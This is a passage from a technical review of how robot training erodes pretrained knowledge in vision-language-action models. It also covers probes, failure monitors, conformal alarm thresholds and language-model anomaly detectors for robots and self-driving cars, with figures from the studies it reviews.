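Their last test covered knowledge that robot data rarely contains. An arm had to put a carrot, placed so that it could always grasp it, on the board showing a named symbol. Prismatic answered a question about where the same board was:

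| Kind of symbol | Prismatic, answering | OpenVLA, placing the carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% |
| Public sign | 62% | 24% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% |

OpenVLA may have kept its ability to recognise colour because colour matters in many robot tasks. The other losses are harder to interpret because only one of the two models had to act. OpenVLA may no longer be able to tell a yield sign from a stop sign, or it may still tell them apart but not use the difference to guide the arm.

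Scores on question-answering tests are similarly ambiguous. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that robot training cut Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of whether named objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, so the score is weak evidence about what its visual features still contained.

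### Better features also improved the movements

Kachaev and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. During robot training, they compared the policy's features u with the features z that a fixed vision network, the teacher, computed for the same k image patches. They minimised:

L = L_action − λ · [sim(u₁, z₁) + … + sim(u_k, z_k)] / k

L_action is the usual error in the predicted actions, sim measures similarity, and λ was 0.2. The second term lowers the total when the policy's features stay close to the teacher's.

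The aligned policy did better in 12 of 13 unfamiliar conditions, and its average success rate rose from about 54% to 60%. The linear classifier's score rose to 82.1%, above that of the released model. Knowledge of symbols recovered much less. Scores for colour and shape improved, but those for traffic signs fell from 29% to 28% and those for weather icons from 32% to 27%.

One of the largest gains, from 43% to 58%, came when objects started in new positions, which Kachaev and colleagues class as a test of execution. A gripper needs a precise position to close on an object, so slightly degraded visual features could be good enough to approach the object but not to grasp it. INT-ACT would record that visual fault as correct intention followed by poor execution.

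The two studies therefore conflict less than their main conclusions suggest. INT-ACT shows that VLAs retain enough recognition to bring an arm near a household object in an uncluttered scene. It also found that they handled reworded instructions poorly, so it does not claim that pretrained abilities survive intact. But Fang and colleagues go too far when they attribute the limitation to low-level control rather than recognition, because their scores cannot distinguish clumsy movement from imprecise perception.

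### Information that the robot holds but overrides

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested more directly whether recognition is lost or goes unused. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Six VLAs mostly closed the gripper where the requested object had been during training.

π0.5 and π0 made similar mistakes after the object was moved, but only π0.5 had located it. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to its new position was 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0, it was close to the average, and the model had already lost this link between name and object before the final round of training.

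Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes from the instruction to the action. On the first route, the image features take in the object's name, and the action expert reads those features. On the second, the action expert reads the instruction directly. π0.5 reached the right object in 29 of 200 trials with moved objects. Blocking the first route reduced this to 0, and blocking the second raised it to 64.

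The location therefore did influence the arm, but a learned link between the instruction and the usual place often overrode it. When the object was in its usual place, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct with the second route blocked. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because both routes led to the same spot.

This made a correction possible without any retraining. Let v be the adjustment that the action expert would normally make to the planned movement, v_g the part due to the first route and v_d the part due to the second. Zhang and colleagues replaced v with:

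v + 5v_g − v_d

On a set of tasks with moved objects, success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Correct reaches for a carton of milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. Reaches for barbecue sauce did not improve, because the model's attention had not reliably picked it out. The model therefore held usable information about some objects but not others.

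This is the best evidence here that information can still be useful when a robot fails to act on it. However, the formula strengthens the link to an object named in the instruction, so it would not help a robot notice an obstacle that nobody mentioned.

### Keeping part of the vision network frozen

Freezing a vision network preserves its pretrained features, because robot training cannot change its weights. But those features are of little use if the rest of the system cannot convert them into movement. When Kachaev and colleagues froze the vision network in OpenVLA, success fell to between 1% and 5%. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) froze an entire vision-language model and trained only the part that produces actions. When that part was a small network, it could hardly use the features, and a more powerful network did somewhat better.

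Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, kept one vision encoder frozen, trained a second one for the robot's task and joined their features. They also wrote actions as strings of digits and mixed ordinary image questions into the robot training. The results for OpenVLA in simulation were:

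| Version | Familiar scenes | Changed backgrounds, lighting, objects and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0% | 52.4% |
| Second encoder only | 55.6% | – |
| Digit strings and image questions | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| All three | 78.5% | 76.6% |

The frozen encoder helped a lot on its own. When combined with the other two changes, it added only 0.3 points in familiar scenes and 3.5 points in changed scenes. Its benefit was clearer when the wording changed. With a reworded instruction to pick up a can, success was 85% with all three changes and 63% without the encoder.

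Results on a real robot were much lower. Across 12 tasks with 25 trials each, the average success rate rose from about 11% to 25% for OpenVLA and from 9% to 30% for π0. These are large relative gains, but both models still failed in most trials. With the extra processing, π0 took 1.70 seconds to produce an action, up from 0.73.

Other methods pull the features back towards their original state. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) measured how similar a model's text features were to those before robot training, where 1 means the same structure. Similarity fell to 0.34 with ordinary training but only to 0.91 with anchoring. Probes also recovered more information about the correct action from the anchored features than from those of any other method tested, so keeping old information need not interfere with learning to act.

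### Writing actions as language

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, trace the damage to the unfamiliar form of robot data. A model has to change a great deal to produce tokens it has rarely used, or to work with an action network whose weights start out random. Their method, VLM2VLA, instead writes movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres.

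The model first writes the next subtask, then a rough plan such as "move left", and finally the distances. This output resembles text the model had already learned to produce, so Hancock and colleagues could leave the original weights fixed and train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. The model kept more than 85% of its original performance on image questions, while OpenVLA scored zero on 10 of the 12 tests.

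Researchers compared robot policies, including OpenVLA and VLM2VLA, in more than 800 trials on a real arm. OpenVLA, which had trained on far more robot data, was best at picking up a carrot or putting it on a plate. VLM2VLA did better when the instruction was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. It also succeeded in 60% of trials at picking up the object above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, although its robot training data included nothing about him.

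The most useful comparison is with a version trained identically on the same data, except that rare tokens replaced the digits. It kept about as much of its ability to answer questions about images, but succeeded in only 30% of the Ash Ketchum trials. Each version had 30 attempts, so the size of the digit version's advantage is uncertain. The result still suggests that a robot's ability to use the knowledge it retains depends partly on the form of the output.

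VLM2VLA takes a median of 6.1 seconds to produce one set of actions. It cannot rotate the gripper, and it relies on a second large model to check whether each subtask is complete. These limits matter little for lifting a carrot from a table, but they would make the method unusable for steering a car around an obstacle.

### Two older studies of extra information

Well before VLAs became common, researchers were asking whether visual information beyond what the training task requires helps a machine act. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V by imitating its autopilot. Some networks received only the camera image, while others also received descriptions of the scene, including the distance to each surface and a label for every pixel.

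On the training roads, nearly all the networks reached their destinations. In new areas, networks given the full set of accurate descriptions succeeded about twice as often as those given only the image. A network that estimated the descriptions from the image also outperformed those given only the image. A network with the same structure that wasn't trained to make those estimates needed about ten times as much driving data to match it.

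A network could imitate the autopilot on familiar roads without learning about distance, but that information was useful elsewhere. This supports keeping more information than the training task requires, with two qualifications. First, Zhou and colleagues chose descriptions that were likely to matter, and distance and pixel labels helped much more than motion or surface colour. Second, the driving networks had the descriptions throughout training, so they learned how to use them, whereas a network that first receives a new signal in a flood has not learned to use it.

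Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, separated the scenes an encoder was trained on from those a policy was trained on. They trained 240 encoders to compress images of a robot finger and a cube into ten numbers from which a second network could redraw the scene. Redrawing the scene requires the cube's colour, which a policy doesn't need in order to reach for the cube. They then froze the encoders and used rewards to train 11,520 policies to reach for the cube or push it.

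The encoders were trained on eight colours and the policies on only four of them. In one test, the finger had to reach for a sphere, a shape absent from the training of both. When the sphere had a colour that only the encoder had been trained on, more than 98.5% of the policies brought the finger within five centimetres of it. When the colour was new to the encoder as well, almost 70% did. Training an encoder on a broad range of scenes can therefore help a policy with much narrower training handle unfamiliar ones.

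More information in the representation did not guarantee that a policy would work with new colours. Policies that earned more reward in training also did better with colours the encoder had been trained on, but not with new ones. A better predictor of performance on new colours was whether a small network could still read the cube's position from the representation. This test takes about a thousandth of the computing needed to train a reaching policy, so engineers can use it to reject a poor encoder before they build a robot's behaviour on it.

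## Whether a robot's internal state gives warning of failure

The features of the policy π0.5 sometimes encoded a moved object's new location while the arm reached for the usual place. A monitor that reads those features might raise an alarm before the gripper misses the object. Since 2025, several groups have built such monitors for vision-language-action models (VLAs). The monitors do well in simulation on tasks like those they were trained on, but less well on new tasks and real robots, and many of their alarms come after the mistake.

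### How engineers train a probe

A probe is a small model that reads one piece of information out of another network's internal representation. To build one, engineers run the policy on recorded episodes, save the numbers that one layer computes at each step, and label each step with the quantity they want to read. They then fit the probe to predict the label, leaving the policy unchanged. The simplest probe is linear:

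prediction = w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d + b

Here z₁ to z_d are the layer's numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Engineers then test the probe on episodes they left out of training.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe on π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remained. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the label at step t of a successful run of T steps is simply 1 − t/T. Their monitor compares the estimate with the clock:

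score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. At step 60, 40% of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 70%, the score is the difference, 0.3, and a high enough score raises an alarm. In simulation, the highest score in each run separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.91, although the probe was trained only on successful runs. Part of that result may come from run length, because the score keeps rising after step 100 even if the probe's estimate stays at zero. Any run that lasts long enough therefore sets off the alarm.

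Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0.5. Although PaliGemma had no robot training, its probe reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in the same test. Much of the warning signal was therefore present in general visual features, and a monitor can detect it without information about how the policy chooses its movements.

### Information that is readable but unused

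An accurate probe shows that a layer contains information about the label, but the policy's later layers may not use that information.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, measured the difference in a simulated arm controlled by OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. They trained a probe on 50,000 pairs of internal features and exact object positions from the simulator. In 300 runs with rearranged objects, they compared the probe's estimate of the target's position with the place where the gripper first closed:

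| Runs | Error of the probe | Distance of the gripper from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In the failed runs, the position a probe read from the features was much more accurate than the one the arm used. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that the fault lies only in the step from features to movement. That conclusion is too strong, because the probe's error tripled in failed runs, and an error of 10 cm is enough to miss a cup.

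To find out whether a policy uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and watch what the robot does. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Many of the entries each track one recognisable thing, such as the gripper being about to close. The researchers held individual entries at a high value while the robot was running.

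In OpenVLA, the arm usually moved as expected. For 12 of 14 movement entries, the share of steps in the expected direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the arm responded in the opposite direction. Raising an entry that normally accompanies movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. A monitor could use that entry to predict the movement, but an engineer who raised it to steer the arm would send the arm the wrong way.

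### SAFE and the "failure zone"

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, looked for a sign of failure common to many tasks. (Their detector is unrelated to the road detector SAFe.) They ran π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that writes its actions as tokens, on ten simulated household tasks and plotted its features in two dimensions. During failures, the points from different tasks gathered in one region, which they called the "failure zone". In one run, the features stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

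A two-dimensional plot can mislead, so the better test is whether a probe detects failures in tasks it never trained on. SAFE uses the policy's last layer before the action output. One version gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Both train on successful and failed runs, and each run has a single label, so training raises the score at every step of a failed run, including the steps before anything went wrong.

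The table gives the average AUROC over four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. The row for comparing successive plans covers only three, because that method does not work for OpenVLA, which plans one step at a time.

| Method | Tasks in the training set | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 82% | 77% |
| Distance to the nearest stored examples | 81% | 74% |
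| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 74% | 74% |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 71% | 71% |

On familiar tasks, SAFE did hardly better than methods that measure distances to stored examples, but on new tasks it led by about four points. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the distance methods also used failed runs, scoring each step by its distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures.

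In two of the four combinations, a method that samples several actions slightly outscored SAFE on new tasks. But sampling ten actions made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE added less than a millisecond. On a real arm, SAFE scored highest in a test of 13 tasks with 60 runs each.

SAFE did much worse when Bhardwaj and colleagues later tested it on another real arm. Its AUROC on new tasks was about 0.9 in simulation but only 0.60 and 0.51 for its two versions on six real tasks, where they scored individual moments instead of whole runs. Their own progress probe reached 0.81. These figures are uncertain because each real task had only 20 test runs. On pouring coffee beans, for example, the progress probe scored 0.26 with that task in its training set and 0.84 without it, which is hard to explain except by chance.

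### Setting an alarm threshold

A conformal threshold limits false alarms by using successful runs that took no part in training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use the simplest version. They record the peak score of each of n successful calibration runs, sort the peaks from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of successful runs in which they will tolerate a false alarm. With 99 runs and an α of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest peak score.

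If the next successful run comes from the same source as the other 99, its peak score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

SAFE uses a threshold that changes over time. At each step, the threshold equals the average score of the successful calibration runs at that step plus a margin. This suits scores that normally rise during a run but works poorly when runs vary greatly in length.

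Neither threshold limits missed failures. A detector that gave random scores could meet the 10% limit while catching only about 10% of failures. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore look for a threshold that raises an alarm in at most a share α of successful runs and catches at least a share β of failed runs no later than the mistake. If the calibration data do not support any such threshold, the procedure returns none, so engineers learn before deployment that the detector is not good enough.

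The two targets also give a lower limit on the share of alarms that are correct. If a share f of all runs fail, that limit is:

fβ / [fβ + (1 − f)α]

If a detector raises a false alarm on at most 10% of successful runs (α) and catches 60% of failures (β), at least 86% of its alarms are correct when half the runs fail. When one run in 20 fails, that minimum drops to 24%. Most of these studies test on roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, so their alarms would be less reliable on a robot that usually succeeds.

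### Why the limit can lapse in a novel scene

The ranking argument requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change any probabilities. A novel scene can break this condition. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and the lighting in an unfamiliar kitchen changes the robot's features so much that the score in every successful run there peaks above 0.65. All of these runs then raise false alarms, despite the 10% limit. If the lighting lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer but the detector misses more failures.

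Podolinsky and colleagues measured how often false alarms stayed within the target rate in 14 experiments with different sets of new tasks. On familiar tasks, a standard conformal threshold met the target in 57% to 71% of experiments, depending on the target. The misses on familiar tasks are not a serious fault, because the guarantee applies to the average over many calibration sets, and any one experiment can land a little above the target. On new tasks, the threshold met the target in at most 21% of experiments.

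The two-target procedure did better. On new tasks, it kept false alarms within the target in 40% to 86% of the experiments in which it found a threshold. For false-alarm targets between 15% and 50%, it found no threshold in four to seven of the 14 experiments.

Engineers can restore the guarantee by recalibrating in the new kitchen. The formula requires at least nine successful runs there for an α of 10%, and at least 99 for an α of 1%. The guarantee doesn't apply until the robot has completed those runs, so recalibration gives no protection on the first encounter.

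### Failure is not the same as novelty

As with image classifiers, novelty does not always match error, since a cup can slip in a familiar scene. Gu and colleagues argue that treating every unseen situation as a failure is too strict for a policy meant to take on new tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation results support them. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs:

| What the monitor measures | Tasks in the training set | New tasks |
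|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the camera image | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Novelty of the policy's features | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Likelihood of failure (SAFE, summed) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress through the task | 0.91 | 0.90 |

The most likely explanation is that every run of a new task looks unusual, whether it succeeds or not, so novelty is little help in predicting which runs will fail. The difference was less clear on the real arm, where the novelty of the policy's features scored 0.69 on new tasks, below the progress probe but above SAFE.

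Prediction error can be an even worse guide to failure. In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model, a network that predicts the visual features of coming frames from the current frame and the planned movement. Prediction error and similarity to the goal separated failures from successes with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.50, no better than guessing, even though one might expect the model's predictions to be less accurate when a task goes wrong.

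The world model's features did contain the missing information. A linear probe trained on labelled successes and failures reached 0.81 per run, and 0.87 after Liu and colleagues trained the model to separate successes and failures that look alike. Prediction error may fail because many mistakes are easy to predict. For example, a gripper that closes beside a cup leaves the scene almost unchanged. The robot does not use this world model while it works, so the result is only indirect evidence about the policy's own features.

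A novelty detector in a car could flag an armchair while it is still far ahead. A detector like SAFE could raise an alarm only once the features began to resemble those of earlier failures, and it would first need many recorded failures to train on.

### Whether the features describe the robot or the scene

Huang and colleagues argue that SAFE does worse on new tasks because internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the robot's behaviour, so a small probe learns what the training tasks look like. Their detector, ActProbe, uses the robot's planned movements instead of these features.

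Many VLAs plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a robot plans ten steps and carries out five, the last five steps of the old plan overlap with the first five of the new one. ActProbe measures the mean squared difference between the two plans where they overlap, as well as the overall size of the planned movements. A small recurrent network combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task.

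Using only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe reached an average AUROC of 74% on new tasks, against 65% for SAFE's summed version. On familiar tasks the two were almost level, at 77% and 76%. This is consistent with SAFE having partly learned the appearance of its training tasks. But ActProbe was unreliable outside simulation. On a real humanoid robot, it was right in 11 of 24 runs and SAFE in five, while random guessing would be right in about 12.

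*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) describes a detector that combines the policy's features with its planned movements and needs no failed runs for training. One part of the detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's last-layer features and those of its training data. The detector uses the same random start for every plan, because varying it would add noise to the features.

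The other part compares overlapping plans and divides the difference by the arm's speed, because a disagreement of one centimetre matters more in slow, precise work. It also averages over time, since a robot may have a good reason to change its plan once. An alarm follows if either part crosses its threshold. These are some of the areas under the precision-recall curve on real robots, where 1 is perfect:

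| Task and policy | Feature distance | Plan consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The combination often scores below the better of its two parts, but it avoids the worst results of each. This is useful because engineers may not know in advance how a robot will fail. The robot can follow a smooth, consistent plan to the wrong place, which only the feature distance might reveal. It can also hesitate in a scene that looks ordinary.

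### How early the alarm comes

An alarm raised after a robot's mistake cannot prevent it, so Podolinsky and colleagues counted a detection only if it came no later than the mistake, using failure times that a vision-language model had marked in the videos. When training their own probe, they used only the part of each failed run before the mistake, so that it would learn what precedes a failure instead of what follows one.

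They plotted the share of failures caught in time against the false-alarm rate and measured the area under the curve, up to a false-alarm rate of 40%. A perfect detector would score 100% and random alarms at most about 20%. The results on new tasks were:

| Test | SAFE, recurrent | ActProbe | Probe trained before the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, π0.5 | 35% | 27% | 48% |
| Household tasks, GR00T | 51% | 30% | 47% |
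| New combinations of familiar elements | 41% | 14% | 47% |
| New skills | 30% | 14% | 39% |
| Real robot | 25% | – | 26% |

This test ranked SAFE and ActProbe in the opposite order from Huang and colleagues. The two teams used different tasks and different measures of how early a warning came, so neither result shows which signal is better. All the detectors did poorly on new tasks. The new probe scored 75% on household tasks from its training set, and on the real robot it was barely better than random alarms.

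An alarm that comes before the visible mistake can still be too late if the robot can no longer recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, estimated when OpenVLA reaches this point of no return. They restored saved moments of failed runs in a simulator and let the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the first tested moment where restarts almost always fail, both from that moment and from every later one tested.

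Before that point, a predictor based on a sparse autoencoder separated eventual failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. The threshold determined how useful its alarms were:

| Predicted chance of failure that raises an alarm | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
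| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Some of this success may come from recognising difficult tasks. OpenVLA completed 80% of its attempts at one task and 12% at another, so a predictor that only identified the task would do better than chance from the first frame. The features came from the earliest layer of the language model, averaged over the image, and they probably contain more information about the scene than about any plan.

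Ahmed and colleagues' monitor responds mainly to mistakes that have already begun. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, but its median alarm came ten steps after the failure started. A late alarm can still be useful if the robot has dropped a carrot, since it can pick the carrot up again, but it would be much less useful for a car.

### Naming what went wrong

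A single score is not enough to determine whether a robot should stop, try again or call a person. Sparse autoencoders might help, because an engineer can look up which entries contributed to an alarm.

Rogers and colleagues found an entry that was usually high when the gripper had stalled beside a coffee pot. Of the 30 runs in which it was highest, 29 failed. In another task, the same entry was high while the robot held a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning depended on the scene. Several other "failure" entries peaked only in the task that OpenVLA completed 12% of the time, where about 26 of any 30 runs would fail anyway. Rogers and colleagues sensibly treat the entries as markers of failure, not causes.

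Ahmed and colleagues used stricter rules for naming entries. They fixed a list of possible names in advance and kept a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time on new runs. If the entry for "gripper about to close" is on while the entry for "gripper near the bowl" is off, the monitor reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. An observer who saw only the gripper closing short of the bowl could not tell this from a misjudged position.

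In simulation, the named entries detected failures about as well as the full set of features, but identifying the type of failure was harder. The written diagnosis gave the right type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and for 3 of 8 failures on a real robot putting a pot and lid on a stove. Detection on that robot was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.70 for the stove task and 0.60 for stacking cups. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this partly to the operator stopping each failing run after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to record.

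Podolinsky and colleagues trained their probe to choose among ten types of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. On new simulated tasks, its accuracy, averaged equally over the types, was up to 79% higher than always guessing the most common type. If all ten types occur in the test, that guess scores 10%, so the probe would score up to about 18%. On a new task with a real robot, the improvement was only 8%. The probe's three most likely types included the right one more often, which could help an operator prepare for the most dangerous of the three.

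### Using a probe to recover

ProbeAct also corrects the arm. It tracks each object's position with its probe and compares it with the gripper's movement. If the gripper closes completely, or rises while the object stays in place, the grasp has failed.

After a first failure, ProbeAct moves the gripper back and lets the policy try again. If the gripper fails again in the same area, ProbeAct places an invisible barrier around that point. Let x be the gripper's position, c the point of failure and r the radius of the barrier. The quantity h = ‖x − c‖² − r² is positive outside the barrier and zero at its edge. ProbeAct then replaces the planned movement u with:

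u + max(0, (−γh − ∇h · u) / ‖∇h‖²) ∇h

The vector ∇h = 2(x − c) points away from the failure, and γ sets how quickly the gripper may approach it. For example, with a radius of 5 cm and a γ of 0.5, a gripper 10 cm from the failure would move only 1.9 cm towards it instead of the planned 5 cm. Movements that do not approach the barrier too quickly stay unchanged.

The barrier keeps the arm from repeating its mistake but does not pull it towards the object, so the policy still has to find another approach. ProbeAct removes the barrier when the gripper gets close to the target's estimated position.

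On a simulated benchmark of changed scenes, ProbeAct raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 69.6% to 74.1%. The gains were largest when the arm started in an unusual position (from 32% to 40%) or the camera had moved (from 56% to 64%). OpenVLA-OFT already handled background changes well, so there was almost no room for improvement on those.

The correction also seems to have done some harm. In one group of 2,591 tasks, the policy completed 151 with ProbeAct that it had failed alone. It completed 1,643 both with and without ProbeAct, and failed 724 both ways. The remaining 73 must be tasks that it completed alone but failed with ProbeAct. Zhang, Park and colleagues have not tested the method on a real robot, where training the probe would require another source of exact object positions.

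## What trials of detection and response together have shown

A detector such as SAFE only raises an alarm. ProbeAct also responds to its alarms, but has done so only in simulation. Other researchers have tested detection and response together on simulated cars, drones and walking robots. Most of these trials are closed-loop, meaning each action changes what the system encounters next, so a late or clumsy response counts against the system even if the alarm was correct.

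### Planning for the worst of several models

An early method, robust imitative planning, needs no separate monitor. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks on recordings of expert driving. Each network k scores a possible path y by the logarithm of how likely an expert would be to drive it in the scene x. The planner then chooses the path whose worst score is best:

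y* = arg max over y of [min over k of log q_k(y | x)]

Suppose a car whose training included no roundabouts is approaching one, and three networks score two paths:

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 14.2 |
| Round the island | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 0.2 |

Two of the three models score driving over the island higher than going around it, so a car with only one of those two would drive over it. The planner goes around because that route scores −4, which is better than the −9 for driving over.

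The novelty score is the variance of the chosen path's scores. If it exceeds a threshold of, say, 5, the car signals an expert to take over. Here the variance is 0.2, so the car carries on. If Model 3 had given the second path −12, the planner would have chosen the island, but the variance would have been 14.2 and the car would have signalled the expert. An adaptive version of the method also retrains on what the expert then does.

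Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the driving simulator CARLA. The networks learned from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then had to drive through scenes that the town lacked. These are the shares of trips completed without a violation:

| Scene | One model | Best score of several | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
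| Hills | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |
| Busy town | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

The "best score" planner also used several networks, but it chose the path with the highest score from any one of them, and it did worse than a single model on roundabouts. The benefit therefore came from how the planner combined the scores. Averaging the scores worked about as well as judging each path by its worst score, but planners using either method still failed on most roundabouts.

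Four seconds before a crash, disagreement between models, measured as variance, was also a useful sign of trouble, while a single model's own score was not. Filos and colleagues set the alarm threshold to limit missed detections, which does not limit false alarms.

Choosing from 64 typical paths was 20 times faster than computing a new one and no worse on familiar roads, but it was noticeably worse in novel scenes, presumably because the typical paths came from ordinary driving. The expert was the simulator's autopilot, which can take over at once, unlike the staff of a remote assistance centre.

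CARNOVEL is a demanding test in one respect, since the networks used to detect novel scenes had the same narrow training as the ones that drove, and the scenes were new to both.

### Scenes in which every object is familiar

Tesla cars have reacted to traffic lights that a truck was carrying and have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In both cases the cars arguably recognized the objects correctly but wrongly treated them as signals they had to obey.

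Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, recreated these scenes in CARLA and added a third group with strange objects, such as an elephant or a boat, in the next lane. The simulated car stopped in unsafe places, including the middle of junctions. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "a car on the road". A language model, text-davinci-003, then answered four questions about each item on the list:

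1. Is it common to see while driving?
2. Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model finally classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous. The table compares it with the Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, a method that estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is:

| Monitor | Signs on billboards | Lights on trucks | Strange objects | False alarms |
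|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| Language model, perfect object lists | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

The result in the first row is weaker than it looks, because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view, but false alarms were counted per image. In the drives that contained anomalies, the language model wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary images. A monitor that flagged 12% of images at random would catch about 72% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The second row is much stronger evidence, because the model caught all 50 anomalies while wrongly flagging only 5% of the ordinary images in those drives.

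Either version would give false alarms often enough to be tiresome in a car. At two checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 22% means one false alarm every 2.3 seconds on average, and a rate of 8% means one about every six seconds. Ordinary traffic lights caused the most trouble, with false alarms on 46% of the images from drives that featured them.

Many of the errors came from the object detector, which reported billboards that were not there. Others came from the language model, which flagged a roadside building on the grounds that it might block the view, but did not flag a stop sign on a billboard, on the grounds that a self-driving car should be able to obey stop signs. Changing the order of the object list reversed both results. The model's explanations also tended to copy the worked example in the prompt.

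GPT-4o, a later model that received the image directly, made similar mistakes. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), it classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, calling it an important safety reminder. It flagged one truck carrying a traffic light, but only because the truck was out of line with the road.

The language model and the older detectors catch different kinds of fault. When Elhafsi and colleagues tested for plain perception errors, such as a mislabelled object, the language model caught 9% of them. SCOD, one of the older detectors, caught 80% but also raised false alarms on nearly half of the error-free images.

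Their second experiment shows that sensible alarms can still be poor predictors of failure. A simulated arm had to put blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to resemble a block or bowl and 16% of the others. But with a lookalike on the table, the arm failed in 52% of the runs that the model flagged and 68% of those it did not. The model flagged objects that might confuse a reasonable observer, but the arm's network often failed for no identifiable reason.

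### A fast check, a slow reasoner and routes kept open

Elhafsi and colleagues tested only detection. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) added a response in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. They also dealt with the main practical obstacle, that a language model may take seconds to answer.

The fast check is a nearest-neighbour detector that compares an embedding of the scene's written description with stored embeddings of ordinary scenes. If the detector raises an alarm, a slower language model decides whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which fallback to use.

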